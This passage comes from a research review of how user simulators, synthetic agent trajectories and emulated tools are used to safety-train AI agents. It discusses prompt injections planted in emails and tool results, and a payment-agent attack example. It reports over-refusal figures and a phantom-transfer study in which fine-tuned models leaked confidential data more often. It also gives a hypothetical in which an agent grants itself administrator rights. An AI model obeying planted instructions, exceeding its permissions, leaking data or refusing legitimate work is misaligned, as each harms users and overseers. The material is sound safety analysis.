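Differences in the transcripts may explain this. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A typical person opened by asking for help with a return, while a simulator might supply a full name, email address, order number and date. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain and simulators to try another approach.

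The study combines six measures of behavior, agent success and user ratings into a score out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. Training on real chats made UserLM-8b more natural in ordinary conversation, but it scored only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think the specialized simulators have trouble following detailed role instructions.

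Prompts meant to make simulated users more realistic have had mixed results. One based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), telling the simulator to be less polite brought its results closer to those of some groups it had simulated badly.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited groups of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most with about 40 members. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users, across six levels of task difficulty.

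| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, aged 55 and over (22 people) | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

These error estimates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, then compared those rates with the results for people. On tasks that had failed all five runs, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. A task with a true success rate of 30.8% would fail five runs in a row 16% of the time, so some of these tasks may have failed all five by chance. Chance failures can't explain the difference between dialects, because the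 simulated results were the same for every group.

In a sample of 45 failed conversations with each kind of user, human users were at fault in 62% and simulated users in 40%. A model that trains with simulated users therefore gets less practice with misunderstandings and incomplete instructions.

In both studies, the people were also acting. Real customers with their own money at stake may be even less patient.

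### How a flawed simulator affects training

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* derives a limit on how much a model's total reward can differ between real and simulated users. Let $\delta_t$ be how differently the two respond to the same conversation at turn $t$, averaged over the model's real conversations, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Over $H$ turns,

$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

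This has the same form as the bound for fixed histories, with the simulator's deviation in place of the student's.

The average can be small even when the simulator leaves out the users who matter most for safety. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 involves a determined attacker, and the simulator imitates everyone else perfectly but never behaves like an attacker. Then $\delta_t$ is at most 0.002, and the bound over eight turns is only $0.002\times36=0.072$ times $R_{\max}$.

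The bound also depends on the model being trained, because $\delta_t$ is an average over that model's own conversations. A simulator that is accurate at the start of training can become less accurate as the model learns to steer it into unrealistic responses.

The main concern in the paper is sycophancy, where the simulator accepts a wrong answer or gives away the right one. The model could then learn to sound confident and win approval without solving the task. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. In its experiments, the reward came from comparing the final answer or document with a reference, so the simulator's approval alone earned no reward, but the model could still have been rewarded for repeating an answer the simulator gave away.

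The remedy was to fine-tune the simulator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, before using it in training. Training with the prompted simulator had made the assistant worse at editing and increased the assistant's average output from 2,470 to 4,000 tokens. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant didn't get worse at editing, and its output averaged 2,270 tokens. In math, the gain from fine-tuning the simulator was no larger than the variation between runs.

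The paper describes this as calibration to human behavior, but a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in both the training conversations and the final test. The result therefore shows that it helps to train with a simulator that resembles the test user, but not whether the assistant would do better with people.

### Distress, escalation and persistence

The customer-service results suggest that prompted simulators would portray several kinds of risky conversation badly. They express less anger than people do, so they probably don't show distress realistically by default. They also reveal information early, but a slow escalation requires the user to hold it back.

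Simulated users also change course too readily, often to accommodate the assistant. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o switched to another approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. A hostile user, by contrast, keeps the same aim while changing the wording.

Developers can prompt the simulator to persist, as the simulated attackers in multi-turn safety pipelines do. Those attackers are useful if they find real weaknesses, even when few people write like them. Realism matters more for teaching a model when not to refuse, because the harmless users in the data have to sound like the people who will make those requests.

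A model trained on real users' messages might play a hostile user more convincingly. UserLM-8b started from a pretrained model that had probably had no safety training, so it may write harmful requests more readily. But its training examples were at most 2,048 tokens long, which is enough for the bookkeeper's eight turns but far too short for a delusion that develops over hundreds of messages.

### OpenAI's simulated mental-health conversations

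OpenAI used to test ChatGPT on fixed conversations about mental health. It describes the ones used for GPT-5.1 as typically very long, with bad replies from older models already in the history. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), the company announced tests that simulate extended conversations instead. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time.

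OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that complied with its policies:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

The simulations and live use have since given different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in the simulated self-harm conversations, but that a live trial showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI says it will investigate the difference.

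The simulated users may be unrealistic, or the live trial may have missed a real decline in safety. OpenAI makes its simulated users adversarial, and such conversations are rare in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 were like the simulated ones, and the unsafe share of those rose from 8% to 10%, the overall rate would rise by 2 in 100,000. The live product also has safeguards besides the model. OpenAI calls the simulated users "realistic, yet adversarial" in both documents but doesn't explain in either how it checked their realism.

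### Validation against clinicians and real conversations

Most published clinical checks assess the chatbot's replies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that experts who reviewed 677 responses to difficult mental-health conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts disagreed up to 29% of the time, according to Platformer. Such ratings help show whether the grading is sound, but not whether a real person in distress would have written the user's messages.

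Outside researchers have built a similar test called SIM-VAIL. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* that the test included 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 simulated users with vulnerabilities such as depression and psychosis. That is only three conversations per pairing. The published study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), includes validation with clinician annotators. Even if clinicians agree with the automated scores, that wouldn't show how closely the simulated users resemble patients.

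*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared how Ash, a mental-health chatbot, performed on published safety tests and in 20,000 real conversations. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Ash's failure rate on the suicide and self-harm tests was between 0.4% and 11.3%. In the real conversations, psychologists found three cases in which a user at risk of self-injury received no crisis resources, and no such cases for suicide risk.

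This doesn't mean the tests exaggerate the danger by the same factor, because they used written prompts instead of simulated users and left out the separate safety classifier that protects real users of Ash. Ash directly answered 11.3% of the suicide-related questions, including many that clinicians considered low-risk, but less than 0.2% of those in the two highest-risk groups. The psychologists reviewed only conversations that an automated judge had flagged and the classifier had missed, so three is a minimum.

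Zhu, Tieleman and Stamatis (2025) made the most direct check of a simulator in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*. They trained a mental-health user simulator against a discriminator, a model that tries to tell simulated users from real ones. After three rounds, the discriminator had become much less accurate. Across versions of a chatbot, failure rates with the simulator also correlated strongly with failure rates in real use. A developer could use such a simulator to choose the safer of two versions. But a simulator can imitate the rarest users poorly, including those in the most danger, even when overall failure rates correlate strongly.

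## How are agent trajectories generated for safety training?

Developers can now generate tens of thousands of safety trajectories at low cost, and small models trained on them carry out far fewer harmful actions. But this training can also make models much less useful. In the best-documented case, the trained agent completed 6% of the harmless tasks on one test, down from 49%. A July 2026 experiment found that deleting the harmful steps from generated trajectories did not reduce the bad behavior that models learned from them.

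Besides a believable user, a generated trajectory needs a small working world. For the payment agent from the bookkeeper example, a generator has to supply:

- tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts
- a starting state, such as an inbox, a list of invoices, an approval register and a bank balance
- a task, here to clear today's open invoices
- a result for every tool call
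- a point where the risk enters, which is the email the agent opens at step 19
- the safe action at that point.

The parts of a trajectory have to agree with each other. If the agent pays an invoice at step 8, the balance it reads at step 9 must be lower. Tool results can come from executed code or from a tool emulator, though it is uncertain how closely an emulator matches the real tool.

### Task first or tool calls first

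A pipeline can start from a task and have an agent work through it. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu et al., 2025) does this for ordinary customer-service work. A language model writes a blueprint with the user's request, the tool calls that should fulfill it and the answers the user should get. A program executes the calls and tests them against the company's rules, and a committee of models reviews the blueprints that pass. A simulated user then gradually reveals the request to GPT-4o, which plays the agent. The pipeline keeps a run only if the agent gives the expected answers and leaves the database in the same state as the blueprint's calls did.

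Letting the generator revise blueprints that failed a check raised the final pass rate from 28% to 70%. In the second stage, 67% of the simulated runs succeeded.

Comparing final states would work well for the payment agent, because a run that sends the $40,000 leaves the wrong balance and the program would discard it. The comparison would miss an agent that only read a private file, because reading a file doesn't change the final state. The pipeline also discards every task that GPT-4o fails three times, though those tasks may be the most instructive.

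*Turnslide* (Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tool calls instead. A model lists the states a system can be in and the calls that each state allows. In the paper's example, a car's engine starts only when the doors are locked and the brake pedal is down. A random walk through the states produces a sequence of calls that obeys these rules. A model then writes the whole conversation around that sequence in a single generation, including the user's messages and the tool results.

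This takes about 27,700 tokens per conversation, compared with 184,300 for the researchers' own reconstruction of APIGen-MT. With 20 million tokens each, this method produced 721 conversations and the reconstruction produced 109. A small Qwen model got 70.7% of the test conversations entirely right when trained on the first set and 53.7% when trained on the second. The first set's larger size could explain much of that gap. The test was probably small, since the scores match 29 and 22 out of 41. Nobody checked the list of states, so any mistake in it would carry over into the data.

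*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) executes the tool calls in a working environment before a model writes the user's request. It uses this order because a model that writes a task and its solution together may produce a solution that doesn't match the task. If the model writes the request last, the calls are already a valid answer to it.

Starting from the tool calls is useful for safety data because a fixed sequence guarantees that the agent opens, for example, a suspicious email, which it might never do if it started from the task. But a model that writes the whole run in one pass may make the agent wary of the email too early, as with scripted user messages.

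### Turning harmful behaviors into tool tasks

These general pipelines contain no deliberate risk. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, add one by starting from sequences of actions that recur in harmful activities:

1. Starting from 42 general capabilities, such as searching the web or managing files, a language model proposes chains of up to five actions that could serve a particular kind of harm. The researchers reviewed the chains by hand and kept 240.
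2. They wrote several concrete tools for each capability, for example three different search engines for web search. If each step of a three-step chain has four possible tools, the chain gives $4^3 = 64$ combinations.
3. A model writes a harmful request that fits a sampled combination and includes every detail the tools need.
4. A model also writes harmless requests for the same chains, along with borderline ones such as legitimate security testing.
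5. A model checks that each request is as harmful or harmless as intended. Mistral-Large, which almost never refuses such requests, then tries them out, which exposes any that lack necessary details.
6. Mistral-Large carries out the harmless requests in the simulated environment, and Claude 3.5 Haiku writes refusals to the harmful ones. The pipeline drops any request that gets the wrong kind of response.

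Suppose a tool chain consists of a web search followed by an email. The harmful request might be to research an employee and send them a phishing message, and the harmless one to find a restaurant and email the employee an invitation to lunch. Because both requests use the same tools, the model can't learn to treat the email tool as a sign of danger.

The finished set has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from existing tool-use data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on it and tested them on AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks and their 176 harmless counterparts.

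| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 53.4% → 64.2% | 0.0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary-Small-v3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 45.9% → 53.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

Two of the models scored higher on harmless tasks even though they refused more of them. Mistral-Large's demonstrations probably improved their skill with tools, so the higher scores don't show the over-refusal. Functionary's refusals of harmless tasks rose from one to 22.

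Without the harmless half of the data, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell from 64.2% to about 35%. The requests seem good, since at least two of three human reviewers accepted 93 of the 100 sampled.

Training also seems to have affected whether the model starts a harmful task more than what it does after starting. On the harmful tasks it still accepted, the trained Ministral scored 50.8% for completing the harmful work, not very far below the original model's 67.4%.

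### When refusing is the wrong response

*AgentAlign* treats safety as a choice between executing and refusing, which the model makes from the user's request and the list of tools. This suits cases where the user asks for something harmful, but the payment agent's user makes an ordinary request, and the risk only appears in a tool result at step 19. Refusing the whole job would leave legitimate suppliers unpaid.

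The agent's next step should depend on what it finds. If the email tells it to forward the supplier list to a stranger, it should ignore the instruction and carry on with the invoices. If the approval register has no entry for the $40,000, it should hold that payment, ask the owner, and pay the other invoices in the meantime. If it has already sent the money and the bank still allows cancellation, it should cancel the transfer. In every case, it should also report the problem to the user.

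Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, give a general reason why refusal is a poor target. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, but a payment is harmful or harmless depending on what the user authorized. They write the condition for a safe action $a$ as

$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

where $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority the action uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted. Refusal is the extreme case in which the agent uses none. A score that only counts refusals can't distinguish an agent that opened one folder from an agent that gave itself access to the whole account to do the same job.

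They also cite earlier tests of models trained to resist prompt injection, instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. The trained models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. In one example, a planted message asked the agent to delete a user account as a demonstration. The original model refused, but the trained one deleted the account, apparently because the message lacked the wording the model had learned to associate with attacks.

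Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make actions safe, because the text the model reads doesn't include the authority it has been granted. They argue that software outside the model has to enforce the limits. I think this goes too far. The payment agent can look up the approval register, and the result becomes part of its history. In the account example, the original model also refused correctly, so its weights must have contained something useful. But Li and Zhao are right about cases where the limit appears nowhere in the input, and software that blocks unapproved payments would be sensible in any case.

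The limits on an agent's actions also differ between deployments. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an action that is fine in a personal workspace may need explicit approval in a shared system. A generated trajectory should therefore include the rules that apply to it, because otherwise the model can't reliably learn why the action was safe.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an earlier system that trains agents to execute harmless requests and refuse malicious ones, and also to ask the user to confirm sensitive actions.

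*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) handles requests that spread a harmful aim over several turns. The pipeline records a complete run, cuts it off at different points, and pairs each beginning with a safe next action that stops the harmful task. It discards beginnings in which the harm has already happened, since the next action can't prevent it. But a model could learn from those beginnings how to undo the damage or report it.

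In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) build training data from the model's own failures. After a failed run, the same model receives the task, the run and the verdict, and proposes several corrected runs. The program resets the environment, executes each proposal and scores it for security, usefulness, over-refusal and valid tool use. If the user's task was legitimate, a proposal that only refuses can't enter the training data.

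After two rounds of this, Qwen3-8B fell for 54.0% of prompt injections on the AgentDojo test, down from 81.2%, and completed 39.2% of the user's tasks while under attack, up from 13.2%. So a model can become safer and more useful at the same time, though an agent that falls for more than half of these attacks is still not safe to deploy. Because each correction starts again from the original state, the data contains no examples of an agent cleaning up after its own mistake.

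### Inserting a risk into a harmless trajectory

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, comes closer to the situation at step 19. Its pipeline builds safety examples as follows:

1. A model writes a harmless tool-use trajectory.
2. It then inserts a risk into the user's request, a tool's description, a tool call or a tool result. A taxonomy of risk sources, kinds of failure and kinds of harm guides the choice, so that the data covers many combinations.
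3. The model writes the safe decision. The agent should reject the unsafe part and still complete the legitimate part where possible. Depending on the case, it may refuse, verify something, warn the user, fall back on a safer action or stop.
4. A small judge model, also called AgentDoG 1.5, reads each safe trajectory. It checks that the agent noticed the risk, made no unsafe call and kept to the user's legitimate aim.

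The judge rejected about one in eight of the 32,787 generated pairs, which left 28,705 safety trajectories. The researchers mixed these with 50,000 harmless ones from three older tool-use collections so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse too readily. The published breakdown sorts the safety trajectories by source, failure and harm, but not by what the agent does in response, so it's unclear how many of them teach anything besides refusal. (Anthropic's generated honeypots likewise put the temptation in the situation instead of the request.)

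To test how much the judge helped, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the harmless data alone, the harmless data plus all the safety data, and the harmless data plus only the safety data that passed the judge. They also tried reinforcement learning, with and without the fine-tuning. AgentSecurityBench measures how often attacks succeed. AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure, among other things, how many harmless tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

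| Training | AgentHarm: harmful tasks refused | AgentSecurityBench: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.4% | 90.4% | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| SFT, harmless data only | 27.8% | 85.2% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| SFT, with unfiltered safety data | 62.5% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 6.1% |
| SFT, with filtered safety data | 75.0% | 23.8% | 42.5% | 6.1% |
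| Reinforcement learning only | 59.1% | 65.0% | 80.5% | 19.4% |
| Filtered SFT, then reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 46.8% | 53.0% | 22.8% |

Filtering improved both safety measures without reducing usefulness, but most of the improvement came from the safety data itself. Adding the data unfiltered cut the attack success rate from 85.2% to 34.7%, and filtering lowered it by another 11 percentage points.

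The 4-billion-parameter version of the judge classified only 72.4% of trajectories correctly on its own team's test. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison across six tests, it had an F1 score of 77.65 for detecting unsafe behavior, slightly below its predecessor's 79.69. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

The drop in completed tasks matters more. Harmless data alone more than halved the AgentDojo score, so the safety data can't have caused that loss. Training on the older collections may have replaced the newer model's good behaviors with worse ones. On AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, adding the safety data reduced the score from 25.0% to 6.1%.

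The paper's claim that its fine-tuning preserves the model's ability to call functions is based on another benchmark, where accuracy rose from 76.0% to 81.1%. The categories used from that benchmark mostly test whether the model picks the right function and arguments, and a model can evidently get better at that while getting much worse at completing tasks. Only 1% of AgentDyn's attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned model, but this isn't very reassuring when the model completes so few tasks.

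### Cheap environments for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires an environment that responds to any action the agent takes. Running real software for thousands of parallel attempts is expensive, so the researchers had language models write small Python simulators. The pipeline picks some tools and plans a task as a graph of tool calls. It then defines the files, emails and other resources involved, and specifies which of them each tool may read or change. A model writes the code for the tools, and the pipeline adds rules that check whether the agent completed the task.

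The pipeline uses these simulators to make two kinds of adversarial task. In the first, the user's request is harmless, but the pipeline plants an instruction in a document or message. In the second, the user asks for something malicious in a clean environment. According to the paper, an ordinary 8-core machine can hold more than 10,000 of these environments, which need about a hundredth of the memory and startup time of full software environments. The training used 15,222 tasks with 323 tools.

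When the environment contains a planted instruction, the reward combines a usefulness score $U$ from the rules with a safety score $S$ from the judge:

$$R = 0.25\,U S + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that completes the task and ignores the planted instruction gets 1, one that completes the task but also obeys the attacker gets 0.5, and one that safely refuses everything gets 0.25. The formula discourages blanket refusal, but it would score the payment agent twice as high for paying every invoice, including the fraudulent one, as for paying nothing.

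This may help explain the last row of the table. Reinforcement learning after SFT restored some of the lost usefulness, but it also raised the rate of successful attacks on AgentSecurityBench from 23.8% to 46.8%. The researchers reported results from the best saved checkpoint, which probably makes reinforcement learning look slightly better than it was. Even so, the model trained with both methods completed less than half as many AgentDyn tasks as the original model.

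### Phantom transfer

A judge that reads trajectories can catch only the harm that is visible in them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested whether training data can still pass on bad behavior after its harmful actions are removed, an effect the paper calls phantom transfer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent does an office or technical job. Its instructions required a step where the agent discovers an obstacle and runs a command that removes it but disadvantages someone else. In one example, an agent analyzing student submissions lowers the priority of an unrelated program that monitors the campus printers. The agent's closing message to the user had to leave out the obstacle and the command. The trajectories contained tool calls and results but no written reasoning.

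For the filtered condition, Gemini removed the adversarial steps and their results from these trajectories. Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote another set that was harmless from the start. A sample from ToolACE was another control.

Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set, then ran it 1,000 times in a scenario from Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests that gives the model a chance to leak confidential information.

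| Training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Adversarial trajectories | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories, adversarial steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude | 11.0% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. More than half of the rise, 10.9 of the 20.3 points, also occurred with Gemini's harmless trajectories, so adversarial instructions aren't needed for much of the effect. The choice of generator also seems to matter a little.

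Dixit concludes that the adversarial tendency is spread throughout the trajectory, but the generation prompts suggest some more ordinary explanations. The instructions for the adversarial set called for tools that monitor resources or check permissions, and those for the harmless set didn't. The filter had to leave the system prompt unchanged, including its list of tools, so the filtered trajectories could still list such tools without ever using them. The filter also had to delete permission checks, which are often the careful thing to do. An agent that never checks whether it may do something is a poor example even if it does nothing harmful. Dixit suggests renaming the tools at random to test whether their names cause the effect. Restoring the permission checks would be another useful test.

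Whatever the mechanism, a developer shouldn't assume that filtering out the bad steps makes a bad trajectory good. Generating a new one from harmless instructions is safer, though the 15.5% figure shows that this isn't enough either. A judge looking for harmful actions would probably pass both the filtered trajectories and those generated from harmless instructions, so only tests of the trained model would reveal the difference.

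The result may not apply to the data in *AgentDoG 1.5*, because the generator in that pipeline is prompted to write a safe decision, and the judge rejects whole trajectories instead of cutting steps out of them. Nobody has run Dixit's leaking test on a model trained that way.

The experiment also used only one model, and SFT stood in for the reinforcement learning that the trajectories were meant to imitate. Running one prompt 1,000 times gives a precise figure for that prompt but little evidence of how the model would behave with a different one. In the same suite's blackmail scenario, rates stayed below 3% for every version of the model. In scheming scenarios based on a second suite, from the evaluation group Apollo, neither the original model nor any of the trained ones misbehaved. The effect may be confined to a few situations, or Llama 3.3 70B may rarely scheme in those scenarios whatever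 its training.

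## Can a language model stand in for real tools?

A language model can imitate tools well enough to teach an agent office work or online shopping. Two studies from November 2025 trained agents on emulated tool results, then tested them in the benchmarks' own software. These agents did nearly as well as agents trained in that software, and sometimes better, but neither study measured safety. Emulators also often lose track of what a tool call has changed. Making them more accurate may not be enough, because some models act more recklessly once they conclude that their surroundings are fake.

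### From emulators to live services

An environment's state is everything in it that a tool call can read or change, such as the payment agent's inbox and bank balance. The main kinds of environment differ in how they track this state.

| Environment | Where tool results come from | Cost and variety | Consistency | Danger during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | A language model writes them | A new tool needs only a description, but every call needs a model | Results can contradict each other | None outside the emulation |
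| Programmed state machine | Code applies fixed rules to a stored state | Each tool needs code, but calls are then very cheap | As good as the code | None outside the program |
| Container | Real software runs in an isolated computer environment | Heavy to run, and limited to software that developers can install | That of the real software | Low while the isolation holds |
| Live service | The actual website or bank | Slow and hard to repeat | Real, but the service can change between runs | Mistakes can be permanent |

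AgentDoG 1.5's small Python simulators belong in the second row. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) see room for a better balance between the reliability of coded environments and the almost unlimited variety of generated ones. They add that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring how closely it matches the real one.

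Live services are poorly suited to reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, note that most live environments have no reliable way to reset and that some actions, such as deleting an item from a real website, cannot be undone.

Simulated tools are usually more reliable than real ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that real tools time out or return incomplete data, while agents often train in environments where every call succeeds at once. Suppose a bank's system sends a payment but times out before confirming it. The agent should check the account before trying again, or it may pay twice. It gets no practice at this if the emulator immediately confirms every payment. Liu and colleagues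 recommend a method from robotics, deliberately varying the simulation, for example by adding timeouts at random.

### ToolEmu, the first safety emulator

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu in 2023 to look for dangerous behavior in agents without building the tools. They gave GPT-4 a description of each tool, the agent's latest call, and the record of earlier calls and results, and GPT-4 wrote the next result. The state of the simulated environment existed only in that record, with no separate database. If the agent deleted a file at step 4, GPT-4 had to leave it out of a folder listing at step 10.

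An adversarial version of the emulator also received a description of what could go wrong in the task and which actions might cause it. It then set up states that were consistent with the tools' descriptions but in which a careless agent would do damage. For the payment agent, the standard emulator might produce an inbox of ordinary invoices, while the adversarial one might add a second supplier with almost the same name as the first. Such a state is rare in ordinary use, so encountering it by chance would take a great many test runs.

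Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be genuine failures in the real world. Ruan and colleagues also took seven severe failures from an emulated command line and reproduced six of them on a real one. Reproducing them took eight hours, while producing them in ToolEmu had taken less than 15 minutes.

That is a good result for a testing tool, because a person can read the flagged failures and throw out the false ones. Errors matter more in training, because nobody reads tens of thousands of emulated runs to remove the unrealistic ones, and the agent learns from them too.

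### How accurately do models emulate tools?

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared emulated results with the recorded results of executed code. The researchers had an agent work in 191 small Python environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds, recorded the state before and after each tool call, and selected 400 calls from 167 of the environments.

The model being tested receives the state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and must predict the tool's return message and every change to the state. Both must match the recorded result exactly. The recorded results come from programs rather than live services, so the benchmark measures whether a model can follow a tool's code, but not whether the tool is realistic.

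Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of state changes. The table shows selected results from that set.

| Changes to the state | State correct, all seven models | State correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Message correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 81% | 95% |
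| 2 | 22–39% | 39% | 90% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 30% | 96% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 5% | 87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 24% | 89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 8% | 45% |

The models almost never invented a change when a call failed or only read something. Their accuracy fell sharply when one call had several effects. It partly recovered at seven changes, probably because those calls were repetitive. In the original set, the long lists of changes that models got right followed a single pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

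Exact matching makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. In one case, a tool that verifies a login code had to update five fields. Qwen3.5 identified all five, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off, so the whole prediction counted as wrong. Among failures with at least three changes, about a quarter involved a value such as a timestamp that the program generates while running. An agent would rarely notice such an error.

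Other errors matter more:

- **Missing side effects.** When a call should have created new entries, such as a log record, and the prediction was wrong, models left out new entries in 68% to 79% of cases.
- **Invented rules.** Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. One said they were duplicates from the same minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. The others said that valid latitudes were invalid.
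- **Invented results.** DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to analyze Toyota's stock, and it added a full analysis of Sony's.
- **Ignoring the given state.** DeepSeek-V3.2 also reported that a task was already complete, although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

Even with reasoning, the models got only 19% to 25% of the calls that changed the state right, compared with 10% to 23% without it. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples. It got 45.3% of states right overall, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, but only 2% when a call made five changes.

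The benchmark is also easier than ToolEmu's task in one important respect. Each prediction starts from a correct state, so one mistake can't cause the next. An emulator that works from the history has to reconstruct the state first. Suppose a run contains ten calls that each make one change, and the emulator gets each one right 81% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the state is still correct at the end is

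$$0.81^{10}\approx12\%$$

### How a silent error teaches the wrong lesson

An emulator can return the right message but get the state wrong, and the agent then has no sign of the error until it reads the state again. For four of the seven models in *EnvSimBench*, at least half of the wrong states on calls with three or more state changes came with a fully correct message.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an outdated supplier list from a shared folder and check that it's gone. The agent makes eight attempts at this task during reinforcement learning:

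1. The agent deletes the file, and the emulator confirms the deletion.
2. The agent lists the folder to check. The emulator produces something close to the original listing, and the deleted file is back.
3. In six attempts, the agent tells the user that the file is still there and asks what to do. In the other two, it gives itself administrator rights and deletes the file again. This time the listing leaves the file out.
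4. The judge awards 1 to the two attempts that ended with a clean folder and 0 to the six that didn't.

A common training method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the attempts receive

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.43}\approx+1.7\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0-0.25}{0.43}\approx-0.6$$

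Training therefore makes the agent more likely to take extra permissions and less likely to ask the user. With a real folder, the first deletion would have worked, so all eight attempts would have earned the same reward and training would not have changed the agent's behavior.

The same error could teach the payment agent to pay twice. If the emulator confirms a payment but later lists the invoice as unpaid, an agent that pays again looks thorough.

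A judge reading the run could easily miss the error, because deletions do sometimes fail. A simple program would catch it by keeping its own list of files and checking every listing against it. Developers could also have the program track the whole state and leave the language model to write only free text, such as the contents of emails. The emulator would then be less varied, but more consistent where mistakes do the most harm.

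### Training on emulated tools and testing on real ones

With error rates like these, emulated training might seem hopeless. But two studies found that agents learn useful skills from it.

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and o4-mini write complete trajectories, including the tool results. Each new trajectory was modeled on an existing one. They fine-tuned small models on the new trajectories and tested those models in the benchmarks' own software.

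On airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test τ-bench, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8 before training, 35.7 after training on about 5,000 existing trajectories, and 49.3 after training on the 90,000 that the emulator had produced from them. Much of the extra gain from the emulated data could come from its larger quantity. But with equal amounts of each kind, Qwen2.5-7B still scored higher on τ²-bench after training on the emulated data, and about the same on two other benchmarks.

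These results don't show that emulation works without real environments. The existing trajectories supplied the tools, the rules and examples of real results, and they covered the same kinds of airline and retail work as the test.

Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of environment in reinforcement learning, using OfficeBench, a set of office tasks that involve several apps. In the emulated version, o4-mini both wrote the tool results and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

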